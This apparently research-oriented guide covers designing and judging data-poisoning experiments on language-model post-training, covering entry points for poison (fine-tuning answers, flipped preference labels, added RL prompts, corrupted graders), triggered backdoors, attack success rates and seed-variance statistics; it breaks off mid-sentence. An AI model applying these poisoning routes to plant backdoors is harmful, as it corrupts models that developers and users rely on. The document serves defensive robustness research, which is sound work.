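# How to judge and run data-poisoning robustness experiments in reinforcement learning

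## Data poisoning and reinforcement learning: the background

Data poisoning is planting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) dates its first use against deep neural networks to 2017, when researchers added digital stickers to stop signs in training images, which taught a classifier to misread signs with stickers. The review found 65 papers on attacks against language models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces an output, something scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers now rely heavily on RL in the last stages of building a language model, so it matters in practice whether poisoning works there and how to test for it.

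### How a language model learns after pretraining

A language model is first trained to continue text from the web. The training that follows is called post-training, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better and the other worse. A developer can use those pairs to train a reward model, a second network that learns to predict the marks, and then run RL against its scores, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. In RL with verifiable rewards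 (RLVR), a program scores the model's output by comparing its final number with a stored answer or by running unit tests on its code.

Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from the research institute Ai2, used all three in turn, with about a million examples for SFT, about a million preference pairs, and only about ten thousand prompts for RLVR.

As objectives, with $x$ a prompt, $y$ an answer, $D$ the dataset, $\pi$ the model and $r$ the score, SFT and RL look like this:

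$$\text{SFT:}\quad \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

For poisoning, the important difference is where $y$ comes from. In SFT it comes from the dataset, so whoever writes the dataset writes the answers. In RL the dataset supplies only the prompt, and the model supplies $y$. (The last term penalises drift away from the starting model. Many recipes for reasoning models now leave it out.)

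For example, one step of RLVR could use this prompt from Lambert's book: "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" Suppose the model samples eight answers. Each is a rollout, meaning one output, or one sequence of actions, sampled from the model during RL. Three give the right answer, 77. Four leave out 2 and give 75, and one wrongly includes 1 and gives 78. The checker scores the three correct rollouts 1 and the other five 0. The update then changes the model's parameters to make answers like the three correct ones more likely and answers like the other five less likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, compares each rollout's score with the scores of the others for the same prompt. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated model.

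If all eight rollouts had been right, or all eight wrong, the model would have learned nothing from the prompt, because no rollout would have scored higher than another. RLVR also repeats its data more than SFT does. Lambert puts ordinary SFT at one or two passes over the data, and RLVR at hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few data points. A single poisoned RL prompt can therefore affect a model many times.

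### RL outside language models

RL is much older than its use in training language models. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers games, robots, drones and communication networks alongside language models. In one textbook exercise, the system must balance a pole on a moving cart. It receives the cart's position and the pole's angle, pushes left or right, and earns a point for every step on which the pole stays up. Its policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) starts random, and each push changes the situation it faces next. A language model has already been pretrained when RL begins, and it usually gets one score for a whole answer.

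Most statistical standards for RL experiments came from the older work. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) examined how much results in simulated control tasks vary when only the random seed changes, and *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) addressed how many runs a comparison needs. The reasoning applies to any noisy training method, but the measured amount of variation may not carry over to pretrained models, since a policy trained from random values is plausibly more likely to turn out unusual.

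### Where poison can enter

Some attackers edit a model's weights directly or distribute a tampered add-on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the literature most often assumes a weaker attacker who can add malicious samples to the training data but has no direct access to the model's parameters. Across SFT, preference tuning and RL, poison can enter at four places.

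- Example answers, in SFT. The attacker supplies prompts together with the answers that the model should learn to give. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points to outside contractors as one way in.
- Preference labels. The attacker swaps the "better" and "worse" marks on some pairs, which corrupts the reward model or, under DPO, the language model itself. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an attack called RankPoison, in which an annotator flips labels and the final model writes noticeably longer answers.
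- RL prompts. The attacker adds or edits prompts and leaves the scoring alone. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports an attack of this kind that had almost no effect on the model's ordinary training performance.
- The reward or grader. Corrupting the scores themselves is reward poisoning. In the primes example, changing the stored answer from 77 to 75 would be enough: a perfectly sound checker would then reward the four rollouts that left out the 2.

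*Backdoors in RLVR* argues that RL, unlike SFT, can be attacked only through rewards or prompts. That fits the list if rewards include the preference labels used to train a reward model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves GRPO out of its experiments on the grounds that GRPO is robust to poisoned preference data under the paper's threat model. This narrower claim is easier to read too broadly, because it doesn't cover poisoned prompts or a corrupted grader.

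Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, which studies often blur. In data poisoning, the victim trains the model with their own procedure, and the attacker controls only some of the data. In model poisoning, the attacker also changes the procedure, for instance by adding a term to the loss, and then hands over the finished model. Success at model poisoning is weaker evidence that data poisoning would work, because the attacker has more control over training.

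### Backdoors, and behaviour that is always on

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so a standard evaluation can miss the backdoor. Other poison works without a trigger and changes the model's behaviour generally, for example by making it refuse fewer harmful requests or write longer responses whatever the prompt. Li and colleagues call the safety-related kind of shift "safety alignment drift" and point out that one attack can produce both a backdoor and a general shift.

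An experimenter can measure the effect of a backdoor by running the same prompts through the same model with and without the trigger. Always-on behaviour has no trigger to remove, so the only baseline is another model trained the same way on clean data. Any chance difference between the two training runs is then mixed in with the effect of the poison.

### Attack success, clean performance and dose

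The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. Fendley and colleagues use a success function to score each output from 0 to 1, and define the ASR as the mean score over the poisoned test set. Clean performance is how well the model does its normal job on untampered inputs. Poison dose is the amount of poisoned data a run receives, given both as a share of the data and as a count of samples.

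In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher trains one model on 10,000 clean examples and a second on the same set with 100 examples poisoned, a dose of 1%. The researcher then tests both models on 200 prompts, with and without the trigger, and on an ordinary benchmark.

| Invented figures | Attacker's behaviour, trigger present | Attacker's behaviour, trigger absent | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
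| Clean model | 6 of 200 (3%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 62% |
| Poisoned model | 150 of 200 (75%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 61% |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 75%. The clean model's 3% is the baseline, since even a model trained without the poison sometimes produces the behaviour. Benchmark accuracy has fallen by one point, which may be damage from the poison or noise.

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for a small wheeled robot trained in a simulator and then tested in a real room. With no trigger in view, the poisoned robot reached its goal without collision in 89.1% of trials, against 91.1% for a clean one. With the trigger on the floor, it carried out the attacker's manoeuvre in 83.5% of trials. Three earlier attacks, from research done almost entirely in simulation, succeeded in between 21.3% and 57.0% of trials on the same robot.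 However, the training procedure includes a separate objective that pulls the robot towards the attacker's chosen action, which by Fendley and colleagues' distinction makes the attack closer to model poisoning than to pure data poisoning.

A poison rate depends on which examples are counted in the denominator. Sanderson and colleagues trained their SFT models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and they reported poison as a share of those 4,500. Their 2% is therefore 90 samples, or under 0.4% of the full SFT set, and it was enough to produce an ASR above 90% immediately after SFT. The absolute number of poisoned samples also matters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* argues, for pretraining and SFT data, that the number an attack needs hardly grows with the dataset. At the dataset sizes in the Tülu 3 recipe,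 100 poisoned items would be 0.01% of the SFT examples but 1% of the RL prompts.

A model can also fit the poisoned data without showing much of the behaviour the attacker wants. In a side experiment, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs in DPO runs. The trained models rated the attacker's answer above the alternative on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but the ASR on new prompts stayed limited. Checking that a model has fitted the poisoned data is therefore not a substitute for measuring ASR.

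### What is random in a run

A seed is a number that determines a computer's sequence of random choices, so reusing the seed reproduces the sequence. Poisoning experiments use two kinds of seed.

The training seed fixes the randomness of a training run: the order of the data, the initial values of any new parameters and, in RL, the sampled rollouts. The model also trains on these rollouts. If a lucky answer turns up early, the update makes similar answers more common, so the model goes on to learn from different text than it would have otherwise. Many poisoning studies, including the one by Sanderson and colleagues, also choose at random which examples to poison.

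The evaluation seed fixes the randomness in sampling answers from a trained model. Developers usually let reasoning models pick among likely next tokens because this gives the best scores, so the same model answers the same prompt differently across tries. Lambert adds that batch size and how the software splits a model across chips can also change evaluation results.

*Let's Play Again* (2019) studied systems that play Atari games and measured how much one trained model's play varies, separately from the differences between training seeds. Repeated testing reduces evaluation noise. For example, the team behind Olmo 3, an open model family, ran a noisy coding benchmark ten times per model to get a more stable score. But ten evaluations of one model still cover only one training run, so they cannot show how another run would have turned out.

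Developers run several training seeds so that they can keep the best model, as Lambert recommends. This is sensible for a product, but reporting only the best seed in an experiment presents luck as a result. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* noted that several well-known codebases already contained tools for finding the best seed.

### Why shortcuts are common

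RL takes a lot of compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Lambert recounts that each SFT run took 36 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. The first RL runs took around five days, including at least one day lost to stability problems. The team later continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours, twelve times as many as an SFT run. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's large-scale RL run for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Poisoning studies mostly use far smaller models and need far less compute, but RL still takes much more engineering than SFT, and its runs are more prone to sudden loss spikes and crashes.

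A new base model means more tuning runs, because the settings that worked for the last model may not work for it. Lambert advises trying ten learning rates over a wide range for each new base model, then searching again within the best part of that range.

Researchers can take three shortcuts to reduce the compute they need. They can train with only one random seed. They can test only one model family, meaning models that share a developer, pretraining data and architecture, such as Qwen2.5 or Llama 3. Or they can run SFT instead of RL and treat the result as a prediction of what RL would have produced.

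## Stating the claim, and what one training run can show of it

Whether a single training seed is enough depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Poisoning studies make four kinds of claim:

- An attack claim: a given attack can succeed. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model trained with RLVR by adding prompts.
- A robustness claim: a model, training method or defence withstands a stated class of attacks.
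- A comparison claim: one training method is more vulnerable than another, for example SFT more than GRPO.
- A threshold claim: an attack starts to work at a particular poison dose.

One good run can establish an attack claim. It can't establish any of the others.

### What one run can settle

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show that a computer system is insecure, but not that an arbitrary system is secure. The same asymmetry holds for poisoning and is easy to quantify.

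Suppose an attack works in some fraction $p$ of training runs, and a researcher does one run. If the attack works in that run, the exact 95% confidence interval for $p$ is 2.5% to 100%. If it fails, the interval is 0% to 97.5%. The two results are equally informative about $p$, but one success is enough to show that the attack can work, since that only requires $p$ to be above zero. Robustness requires $p$ to be close to zero, and a single failed run is compatible with an attack that works almost every time.

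The upper limit falls slowly with further failures. After $n$ runs without a success, it is $1-0.025^{1/n}$. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply this to their own RL experiments, in which coin tosses decided the rewards. They calculate that after eight runs with no successes, the true success rate could still be about 37%.

Those eight runs would also cover only one attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. The guide is about adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a finished model), but the same reasoning applies to poisoned training data. It also explains why random testing is a poor substitute for an attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding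 a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one. An experiment can therefore support at most a bounded robustness claim, which names the attacks tried and gives an upper limit on how often they succeed.

Herley also concludes that nobody can refute a claim that some safeguard is necessary. For example, an unfiltered pipeline that has had no trouble doesn't refute the claim that "no RL pipeline is safe without a data filter", because trouble may still come.

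For the attack claim, one good run needs a clean comparison, and how much comparison is enough depends on the behaviour. If the attacker plants a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, one poisoned model and one clean model are usually enough, because a clean run is very unlikely to develop a strong response to that trigger by chance.

Always-on behaviour is harder to establish from one training run. Mao and colleagues did eight coin-toss runs from one checkpoint of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, changing only the training seed. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems started at 21% and, after 500 steps, ranged from 0% to 82% across the runs. If one of these runs were labelled "clean" and another "poisoned", the imaginary poison would appear to change accuracy by as much as 82 points.

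This is an extreme case. When the same checkpoint was trained on correct rewards, all four runs finished between 98.5% and 100%. The 82% also came from a lenient scorer, and under a scorer that rejected responses without the requested answer line, that run got 0%. Still, someone who has done one clean run and one poisoned run can't tell whether results in their setup vary slightly or widely from run to run.

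A comparison claim has this problem on both sides. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with identical settings and different seeds. The researchers divided the ten into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves came out so different that a t-test gave p = 0.0016. With the labels "method A" and "method B" on them, they would have looked like a clear finding. (There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two fives, and some of them are bound to look lopsided, so this demonstrates what can happen and doesn't estimate how often.)

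A threshold claim combines an attack claim with a robustness claim. Sanderson and colleagues showed that 90 poisoned SFT samples are enough for the attack to succeed in their setup. To call 90 the threshold, they would also need to show that the attack fails at lower doses, which takes repeated runs at each dose. Close to the threshold, some runs will probably succeed and others fail, so it is better to define the threshold as the dose at which a stated share of runs succeeds, such as half, than to look for a single dose at which the attack starts working.

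### Writing a claim that an experiment could refute

"RLVR is robust to data poisoning" isn't testable as it stands because it doesn't include a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a defence claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could edit the model's weights.

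An invented claim that an experiment could refute might go like this:

> An attacker can add up to 100 prompts to a set of 10,000. The attacker knows the training recipe but can't alter the grader. Model M trains on the combined set with GRPO for 500 steps. In fewer than one run in ten, the final model's ASR with the trigger present will be at least 10 points above the average for clean-trained models.

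The claim states the attacker's access first, because "data poisoning" covers everything from a few extra prompts to a corrupted answer key. That access also determines what would refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues insist that anyone trying to break a defence must stay within its stated threat model. A successful attack through the grader would be worth knowing about, but it wouldn't refute this claim.

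The more the attacker knew, the more impressive a successful defence is and the less impressive a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence on the assumption that the attacker knows exactly how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure. That is reasonable when testing a defence, but in an attack paper it limits the claim to attackers who have that information.

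The claim should state the dose both as a count and as a share of a stated total. It should specify the model and training method just as precisely. "GRPO" alone doesn't identify a procedure, because the starting checkpoint, the number of steps and the number of rollouts per prompt could all plausibly change the result.

The definition of the outcome needs a behaviour, a way to score it and a time to measure it. Fendley and colleagues use the term persistence for how well an attack survives new conditions, such as more fine-tuning on clean data. If an attack works at the end of SFT but disappears during the RL that follows, whether it counts as a success depends on when the behaviour is measured.

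Researchers are most tempted to leave out the margin. A small, noisy experiment is likely to find no statistically significant difference between poisoned and clean models whether or not the attack worked, so that result alone doesn't show that the attack failed. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem. The researcher sets the margin, which is the largest acceptable deterioration, in advance and then checks whether the data rule out anything worse. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study of image generators trained on different sources of reward, sets such numeric margins separately for each measure and each base model.

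The acceptable margin depends on the behaviour. It may be disastrous for a coding model to insert a security hole in 3% of triggered requests, but it hardly matters if a chatbot is wordier in 3% of its answers.

### Mean, share or worst run

Several runs give several ASRs, and the researcher has to decide what to do with them. Consider two attacks with invented results:

| Invented figures, ten runs each | Attack A | Attack B |
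|---|---|---|
| ASR by run | 30% in all ten | 93% in three, 3% in seven |
| Mean ASR | 30% | 30% |
| Runs above a 50% harm threshold | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Worst run, from the defender's side | 30% | 93% |

Suppose a single company trains once on the poisoned data and deploys the result, so the attacker gets only one try. If every triggered response does the same amount of harm, the mean ASR determines the expected damage, and A and B are equally bad. If the attacker needs a backdoor that works reliably, the right measure is the share of runs above the threshold, which gives B roughly a 30% chance of working and A almost none.

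An attacker who can retry is in a different position. In data poisoning the attacker can't choose the victim's seed, but can plant poison in a public dataset that many developers train on, or contribute to one version after another. If a share $q$ of runs ends above the threshold and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $q$ at 30%, that probability is 83% after five tries and 97% after ten. A defender facing this attacker should care about the share above the threshold even when it is small.

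Anyone who reports a defence's worst run, the case a defender fears, should also give the number of runs, because adding runs can only make the worst result worse or leave it unchanged. A defence tested with five seeds will therefore tend to look better on this measure than the same defence tested with fifty. Mao and colleagues, who plot the best score among their runs, similarly caution that it depends on the number of seeds and estimates neither the average performance nor an upper limit.

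Results as uneven as Attack B's do occur in RL. The eight coin-toss accuracies from before, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1, 8, 13.5, 14, 21.5, 40 and 82%. Their mean is 22.5%, close to the 21% at the start, so someone who saw only the mean would conclude that little had changed.

The interquartile mean does even worse here. It drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest, which gives 14.25% for these eight runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a replacement for the ordinary mean when comparing RL algorithms. It is sensible for that purpose because it stops one lucky run from making an algorithm look better than it is. But if these numbers were ASRs, it would drop the run a defender most needs to know about.

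Whether a run counts as a success can also depend on which checkpoint is measured. Mao and colleagues did 96 coin-toss runs from checkpoints in the later part of OLMo-2's pretraining. Only 15 finished at 50% accuracy or above, but 35 reached that level at a scheduled evaluation along the way. ASR could behave similarly. If the developer always deploys the final model, the final ASR is the right measure. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best benchmark score may pick one where the backdoor was at its strongest, so a study of that situation should select checkpoints the same way.

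All of this is best decided before the results come in. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) compares methods for stabilising RL and finds that the winner depends on the measure. The method that led on validation accuracy at step 40 came fourth on the highest training reward over a 100-step budget. If Verma had chosen between those measures after seeing the results, he could have picked the one that favoured the method he preferred.

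### What counts as a run

A researcher who tests one poisoned model on a thousand prompts gets a thousand answers from a single training run. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes evaluation prompts as repeated measurements within a trained policy and warns against pseudo-replication, the mistake of counting them as independent training runs.

This mistake can make the error bars far too narrow. Suppose five poisoned runs have ASRs of 5%, 20%, 40%, 55% and 80%, each measured on 1,000 test prompts. The mean is 40%. Pooling the 5,000 answers as if they were independent gives a 95% interval of about ±1.4 points. Treating each run as one observation gives a standard deviation of 29 points, a standard error of 13, and a 95% interval of about ±36. The narrow interval applies only to these five models, so anyone who wants to know what the attack would do to a sixth has to use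 the wide one.

Prompts still matter, because too few of them make each run's own ASR imprecise. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* gives a procedure that uses both levels properly, with five training seeds per method. For each seed, compare the method with its baseline on the same prompts and average the differences, so that easy and hard prompts cancel out. That leaves five numbers, one per seed. The standard error comes from the spread of those five:

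$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{\mathrm{sd}(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_5)}{\sqrt{5}}$$

Here $\delta_s$ is the average difference for seed $s$. In a poisoning study, it would be the rate at which the poisoned model shows the behaviour the attacker wants, minus the clean model's rate.

Checkpoints aren't separate runs either. Ten checkpoints from one run share nearly all of their history, so bad luck early in the run may affect all ten. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the training run as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as repeated measurements of that run. It applies the same rule to any further training that starts from those checkpoints.

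Suppose a team studying persistence poisons one model during SFT, then does five RL runs from it to see whether RL removes the backdoor. The five runs show how much the RL stage varies for that one poisoned model, but not whether a second poisoned SFT run would have produced a backdoor that is harder to remove. To learn that, the team has to repeat the SFT stage too. Similarly, if the claim is about any 100 poisoned prompts of a certain type, each run should draw a fresh 100. Otherwise the claim should be limited to the particular set used.

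### When one seed is enough

Verma's book has a chapter on whether there are exceptions for researchers who can do only one run, and another on auditing his own earlier claims. The book is self-published, and its rules come from a practitioner's experience with RL runs on one or a few GPUs. No outside reviewer has vouched for them, but the distinction the book draws is still useful.

Verma accepts a single seed when he can bound the measurement's error from the trial itself. His example is speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a component that uses little compute propose tokens for the main model to accept or reject. He measured how many proposed tokens the model accepted at a time. The results varied little across prompts (standard deviation 0.082) and by only 1.6 percentage points across the sampling temperatures he tried. He put the error at about ±2 points without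 running a second seed. Generation speed also qualifies if the experimenter times repeated batches.

He rejects a single seed as evidence for a 2-point gain in accuracy from RL, because differences between training runs could obscure a gain that small. He also rejects it as evidence that a method is stable, because stability depends on how much runs differ.

An ASR can support a claim about one finished model or a claim about training. "This model, which we are about to release, has a backdoor" is about one finished model, so testing it on enough prompts will bound its ASR. "This attack produces an ASR of 75%" is about training, so it needs more runs. Verma's looser wording suggests that a small spread within a trial could show that the spread between seeds must also be small. That may be fine for a claim about a finished model, but not for one about training. Each of Mao and colleagues'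 eight models had a sound accuracy measurement on the same 200 questions, yet their accuracies ranged from 0% to 82%.

Verma also points out that a one-seed result may fail to reproduce for reasons unrelated to seeds. In one of his cases, a change in a software library caused the failure, so he recommends recording the version of everything used in the run.

In the audit chapter, he applies his later standards to his earlier results. His finding of an early plateau on a grade-school maths benchmark held up. The evidence for a loss of reasoning ability after full fine-tuning was stronger than he had first claimed. He retracted a claim, based on one seed, about whether a model trained with its weights stored in 4 bits does as well as one trained in the usual 16.

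The book gives contradictory accounts of which claim he retracted. The audit chapter lists it as "4-bit matches 16-bit", but a later chapter and the appendix list it as "16-bit wins by 6.7 points" and say that the finding of a match was still valid. The later account is more believable because it includes figures. The 6.7-point gap came from a 30-problem maths test, where it amounts to two problems. Over four seeds, the 4-bit model averaged 52.5% and the 16-bit model 50.0%, which is not a significant difference.

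Even the corrected figures may be weaker evidence than they look. The same table gives a spread over four seeds for the base model, which had no RL training, so those must be evaluation seeds. If the trained models' seeds are also evaluation seeds, as seems likely, Verma replaced one test of each model with four but still compared only one training run per format.

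## How much runs differ, and how many are needed

The number of runs a study needs depends mainly on the between-run spread, the standard deviation (SD) of a result across training runs that differ only in their seed. A new attack on a new model has no published figure for this spread. Figures from other setups give a rough idea, but many come from varying only the evaluation seed, so they don't include variation from training.

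### Spread over evaluation seeds

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the evaluation seed. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on two maths tests with 30 and 40 questions, where one answer is worth about 3 percentage points.

The 15-point figure is probably not an SD. If answers to different questions vary independently, the SD on a 30-question test can't exceed 9.1 points, and the largest SD in the paper's main results table is 9.0. The 15 may be the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring seeds. Even an SD of 5 points is enough to hide a small gain, and Hochlehnert and colleagues advise using at least ten evaluation seeds on tests this small. When they retested published RL models that way, most of those trained from a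 small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant gain over their starting model. Those results apply to the released models, not to the training methods in general.

Evaluation noise is a smaller problem for most ASRs, because a poisoning study can use hundreds of test prompts. At an ASR of 20% on 500 prompts, the standard error from sampling is 1.8 points. Hardware may matter more. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on the 30-question test, even after averaging over seeds. Researchers should therefore test clean and poisoned models on the same machines with the same software.

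### Spread over training seeds

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used SFT to teach open models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing datasets and recipes, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the training seed. The benchmark was fixed and the models always chose the most likely next token, so evaluation seeds did not affect the scores. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points and an SD of 4.4. Every effect they had interpreted from single runs was smaller than that range, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

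Three runs don't pin down the SD either. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Other measurements from the same three models varied by very different amounts. The share of answers without the requested final line was 10%, 41% and 3%, while typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. On a logic test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that a single change of seed cut a model's recall on items whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3% but did not affect the other two answer classes. An ASR also measures one narrow behaviour, so the SD of overall accuracy could be far too small to use for it.

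In RL, Mao and colleagues' eight coin-toss runs had an SD of 27 points, while their four runs from the same checkpoint with correct rewards had an SD below 1. Changing only the reward changed the spread about thirtyfold. Since poison also changes what a model learns from, poisoned runs may vary much more than clean ones, and a pilot study with only clean runs could badly underestimate the spread.

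Some recent papers use several training seeds without making the spread easy to find. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models with RL at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and reports that its main trade-off held across seeds at both sizes. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents choose data for SFT. It used three training seeds for two of its three agents, but its main table gives only the means. One agent's data raised scores by 0.6 points on average, and readers can't tell from the table whether this was luck.

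None of these figures is an ASR. Poisoning studies can report the ASR of every run, which takes one line in a table, so that later researchers can calculate an SD and use it to plan how many runs they need.

### More runs or more prompts

Suppose a researcher does $R$ training runs and tests each on $M$ prompts. Let $\sigma$ be the between-run SD and $p$ the average ASR. The variance of the mean ASR is then approximately

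$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean ASR})\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{R}+\frac{p(1-p)}{RM}.$$

The first term comes from differences between training runs, the second from testing each model on a limited number of prompts. Extra prompts shrink only the second term. With a between-run SD of 10 points and an ASR of 20%, the standard errors are:

| Invented figures | Answers scored | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run, 500 prompts | 500 | 10.2 points |
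| One run, 5,000 prompts | 5,000 | 10.0 points |
| Five runs, 500 prompts each | 2,500 | 4.5 points |

Using ten times as many prompts reduced the error by 0.2 points. Using five runs reduced it by more than half, with half as many answers to score as in the second row.

The formula assumes that each run gets a fresh sample of prompts, but studies normally use the same prompts for every run. If those prompts are unusually easy to attack, more runs won't average out the resulting error. The effect is small in this example, where the standard error for five runs would be at most 4.8 points.

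### What three runs can show

Experiments commonly use three runs. Suppose three poisoned runs end with ASRs of 5%, 12% and 40% (invented figures). The mean is 19% and the SD is 18.5 points, so the standard error is 10.7 points. The usual 95% interval multiplies the standard error by a value from the t-distribution, to account for the SD itself being an estimate. That multiplier is 4.30 for three runs, which gives an interval of 19 ± 46 points. The multiplier falls to 2.78 for five runs and 2.26 for ten.

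An interval from −27% to 65% includes impossible negative values because the method assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which an ASR near zero can't have. Even so, we can learn very little about the mean from three runs this far apart.

The bootstrap does not avoid the problem, because with three runs its 95% interval is just the range of the data. The method draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed runs, computes the mean of each sample, and takes the middle 95% of those means as the interval. Three runs give only 27 possible ordered samples, and one of them is the 40% run drawn three times. That is 3.7% of the samples, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at the top, so the upper limit is 40%. The lower limit is 5% for the same reason. If the true distribution is symmetric, the range of three runs misses the true mean one time in four.

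*How Many Random Seeds?* measured how often statistical tests find a difference between algorithms when there is none. It took 42 runs of a single algorithm on a simulated running task, repeatedly drew two groups at random, and compared them as if they came from different algorithms. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a significant difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, found one only slightly more than 5% of the time. The paper recommends using Welch's test, setting the significance threshold below 0.05, and avoiding the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

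*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends bootstrap intervals for studies with as few as three to ten runs per task, but this advice doesn't carry over to a poisoning study with one model and one ASR per run. The paper's main benchmark has 26 Atari games, and the runs of each game are resampled separately before being combined. Ten runs per game therefore supply 260 scores, while ten runs of the poisoning study supply only ten. In the paper's own check, ten runs per game gave good intervals and three gave intervals that were too narrow.

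Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that many more seeds were needed. They ran eight algorithms on 14 simple tasks, about 334,000 times for each algorithm on each task, and treated the results as the true values. They then drew small samples from these runs and checked how often bootstrap intervals contained the true values. The intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 seeds per algorithm and task, depending on how they weighted the tasks. But they also corrected for 112 comparisons, which made each interval depend on the extreme tails of the bootstrap distribution, which small samples estimate worst. A study with one comparison doesn't need that correction, so this result alone doesn't show that it needs 100 seeds.

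### Counting compromised runs

Often the useful result is the number of compromised runs, meaning those whose ASR ends above a harm threshold that the researcher set in advance.

If all three poisoned runs are compromised and none of three clean runs is, Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per group. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs are compromised, and the test counts two of them, the observed result and its reverse, in which only the clean runs are compromised. The lowest possible p-value is 0.03 with four runs per group and 0.008 with five.

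This test is too conservative for a backdoor with an arbitrary trigger, because it doesn't account for how unlikely a clean run is to respond to the trigger by chance. It is more useful for behaviour that needs no trigger, or for comparing how often SFT and GRPO produce a compromised model.

For a robustness claim, the researcher hopes to see no compromised runs at all. The limits given earlier were two-sided. Here only the upper side matters, so a one-sided 95% limit of $1-0.05^{1/n}$ is enough:

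| Runs, none compromised | The true share of compromised runs could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The hypothetical claim in the previous section was that fewer than one run in ten would end above the margin. Supporting it takes 29 runs if none is compromised, or 46 in total if one is. The researcher should decide before starting whether to allow for one compromised run.

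For larger $n$, the upper limit is approximately three divided by $n$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos apply this "rule of three" to a model that produced no Greek reasoning in 1,000 attempts and get an upper limit of 0.3%. Their limit applies to the answers of one finished model. If three poisoned models each resist 1,000 triggered prompts, the upper limit on the share of compromised runs is still 63%, because only three runs were tested.

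### How many runs it takes to find a difference

Now suppose a researcher wants to know whether two conditions differ in their mean ASR, with $n$ runs in each and the same between-run SD in both. The difference between the two means has a standard error of

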